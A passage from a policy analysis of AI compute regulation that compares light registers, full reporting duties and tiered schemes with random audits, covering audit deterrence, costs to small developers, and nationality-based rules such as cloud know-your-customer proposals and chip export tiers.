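Extending full duties to the other 285 companies would take about 95,000 hours a year and add 24 observed units, which is nearly 4,000 hours per extra unit. Putting the same companies on a light register would take about 2,600 hours, or 107 per unit. The narrow scheme takes 69 hours for each of its 72 units.

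If 40% of the activity left the narrow class, the light register would look even better. It would need 53 hours for each extra unit, while the narrow scheme would need 104 hours for each of the 48 units it still covered.

A light register of everyone seems worthwhile if officials mainly need to know who is active and whether activity is moving. Full duties for everyone would be worthwhile only if the smaller companies' detailed reports were very valuable, which is unlikely if most of those companies never train a frontier model. The case for covering everyone, even lightly, is weakest when a few companies dominate an activity and can't easily move it. Ownership of AI chips comes fairly close to this, since five companies dominate it.

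A tiered scheme takes more work than either alternative, because it includes both kinds of filing and the audits. The comparison below assumes 30 audits a year, each taking 100 hours for the company and 100 for the agency. It also assumes that officials spend 20 hours on each quarterly report, as the Department assumed for its notifications, and one hour on each light filing.

| Design | Company hours a year | Agency hours a year | Units observed in detail | Units observed at all |
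|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for 15 companies | 5,000 | 1,200 | 72 | 72 |
| Light register of 300 | 2,700 | 300 | 0 | 96 |
| Tiered scheme with audits | 10,600 | 4,500 | 72 | 96 |

On these assumptions, even the tiered scheme would need little more than two full-time officials, though 20 hours is probably too short to review a frontier developer's security seriously. The table also assumes that 10% of the activity would still leave the top tier. The share might be smaller, because a company that moved work to a smaller partner would know that the partner had to register too.

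According to the Federal Register, the Department compared its proposed cloud rule with having no rule and with exempting small companies. It ruled out having no rule because the president had ordered it to propose one. It rejected the exemption because attackers could use an exempt provider to reach the rest of the network. This is an argument about displacement, but the Department did not estimate how many attackers would move to exempt providers. It also said it lacked the data to put a precise value on the rule's benefits.

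The quarterly reporting proposal did not compare a narrow class with a wide one either. Both choices were based on argument, without a simulation, a full cost-benefit comparison or a structured survey of experts.

### Random audits below the top tier

Heim and colleagues observed that in 2024 neither Biden's order nor the EU's planned AI Act had a practical system of randomised inspections. An auditor of a light register could compare a company's declared compute with its cloud invoices, chip inventory and electricity bills, which is much less work than judging whether a model is safe.

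With 30 audits a year among 285 companies, each company has a 10.5% chance of an audit in any year and a 28% chance over three years. Whether that deters false filing depends on the penalty. A company that understates its compute to avoid 333 hours of full reporting saves about $52,000 a year, at the $157 an hour the Commerce Department assumed for a lawyer. To make lying unprofitable on average, the fine would have to exceed about $500,000 if every audit exposed the lie, or about $1 million if only half did.

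New York's daily penalty for failing to register comes to $365,000 a year, which would be too low on these figures. A customer that faced losing its chips, rather than just doing paperwork, would have far more to gain from lying.

Random selection also lets officials estimate how common false filings are. If three of the 30 audited companies had filed false figures, the best estimate for the whole group would be 10%, although the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. An agency that audited only suspicious companies might find more false filings, but it could not tell how common they were in the whole group.

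Officials may want to audit companies just below the top tier more often, because those companies have the most reason to understate their compute. They can do this and still estimate the total if they give each result the right weight. Suppose they audit 10 of the 20 companies closest to the boundary and find two false filings, then audit 20 of the other 265 and find one. Each audited company near the boundary represents two companies, and each of the others represents about 13. The estimate is therefore

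2 × 2 + 1 × 13.25 ≈ 17 false filings,

or 6% of the group. Simply dividing three by 30 would give 10%.

Auditors who choose names from the register will never select a company that failed to register, so officials would still need outside evidence.

### Small developers and competition

Limiting duties to large companies protects new competitors from a cost that is minor for larger firms. Under the upper estimate for the cloud checks, the average company would pay about $93,500 a year, which is nearly 5% of revenue for a reseller that takes in $2 million. Under the lower estimate, the average would be $13,800, or 0.7% of that reseller's revenue.

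Many of the companies that could be covered are small. About 99% of the telecommunications resellers in the Department's upper estimate have fewer than 500 employees. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warns that the definition of a provider might also include services that only route internet traffic or look up web addresses, and would probably impose complex duties on smaller companies.

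The opposite objection is that a narrow class misses small developers with dangerous models. Omaar argues in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use. A threshold of 10^26 operations would burden very few such projects, because a training run of that size is so expensive. The risk of missing capable models is more serious, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

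But a register of all large compute users would only partly solve this problem. It could reveal a developer that trained a capable model with a tenth of the threshold, though not one that trained a biological model on four servers, because four servers would not make it a large user. Lowering the general threshold far enough to include that developer would bring in thousands of harmless companies.

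BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, with a much lower threshold. This would have created a second narrow class for one risk. Small developers would still have had to come forward, but the survey would have covered a university laboratory studying proteins and left out a similar-sized company that makes chatbots for shops.

Heim and colleagues defend narrow coverage on grounds of cost and competition. They expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it applies only to providers that can support large-scale AI and to customers whose projects cost at least tens of millions of dollars. The argument is persuasive for reporting duties, because reporting costs little compared with such projects. It does not extend to a rule that lets officials refuse service, since losing access to compute could put even a large developer out of business.

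Supporters can also point out that a narrow class could change over time. BIS expected to cover more companies as the technology advanced, but it also planned to update the thresholds, which could limit the increase.

### Classes defined by nationality

A class defined by nationality raises different objections, because it treats two companies unequally even when they do the same work. Governments argue that the customer's country is part of the risk, since its military or intelligence services might use the results. This argument supports restricting a developer with ties to a hostile state better than it supports collecting data on every foreign customer, since most of them come from friendly countries.

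By 2024, allies had begun to complain about the Commerce Department's cloud proposal. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that American reporting plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. The experts also feared the plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo think the pushback may partly reflect the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer with a commercial interest in the outcome. They also warn that a scheme run by the United States alone could encourage European governments to favour local cloud companies.

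A nationality test can also burden people it is not meant to cover. CCIA (2024), a trade association for communications and technology companies, argued in comments on the cloud proposal that providers would have to verify every customer because they had no other way to find out who was foreign. The proposal's text partly supports this, since it would require reasonable checks on anyone who claimed to be American. A scheme that covers a class defined by nationality can therefore cost as much as a wide scheme, even though it covers fewer people.

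According to Allison and Triolo, American officials could reply that the training reports would at first concern only a few foreign companies. They add that most major developers in Europe and other democracies had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily. This reply works for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which had no minimum size.

A country's place in a scheme can matter much more when officials control access, as restrictions on chips show. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Department never enforced, put India, Israel, Poland and dozens of other countries in a middle tier with a national limit on computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) concluded that companies based there would be at a significant disadvantage. A company with a special certification could receive more than six times its country's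 ordinary allowance, while uncertified companies would have to race each other for what was available.

The November 2026 rule that replaced it still favours American data centres over local ones in Southeast Asia and Brazil. It also adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

A size threshold that applied to both domestic and foreign customers would avoid some of these objections. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the American scheme to domestic customers at the frontier, mainly because risks can also arise at home. Allison and Triolo suggest that each developer report to its own government, and that governments share selected information under agreed rules. American cloud providers would confirm that a foreign developer had notified its government, but would not routinely send the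 details to the American government. The arrangement would need a separate rule for developers from countries outside the agreement, and Allison and Triolo expect bringing in China to be the hardest part.
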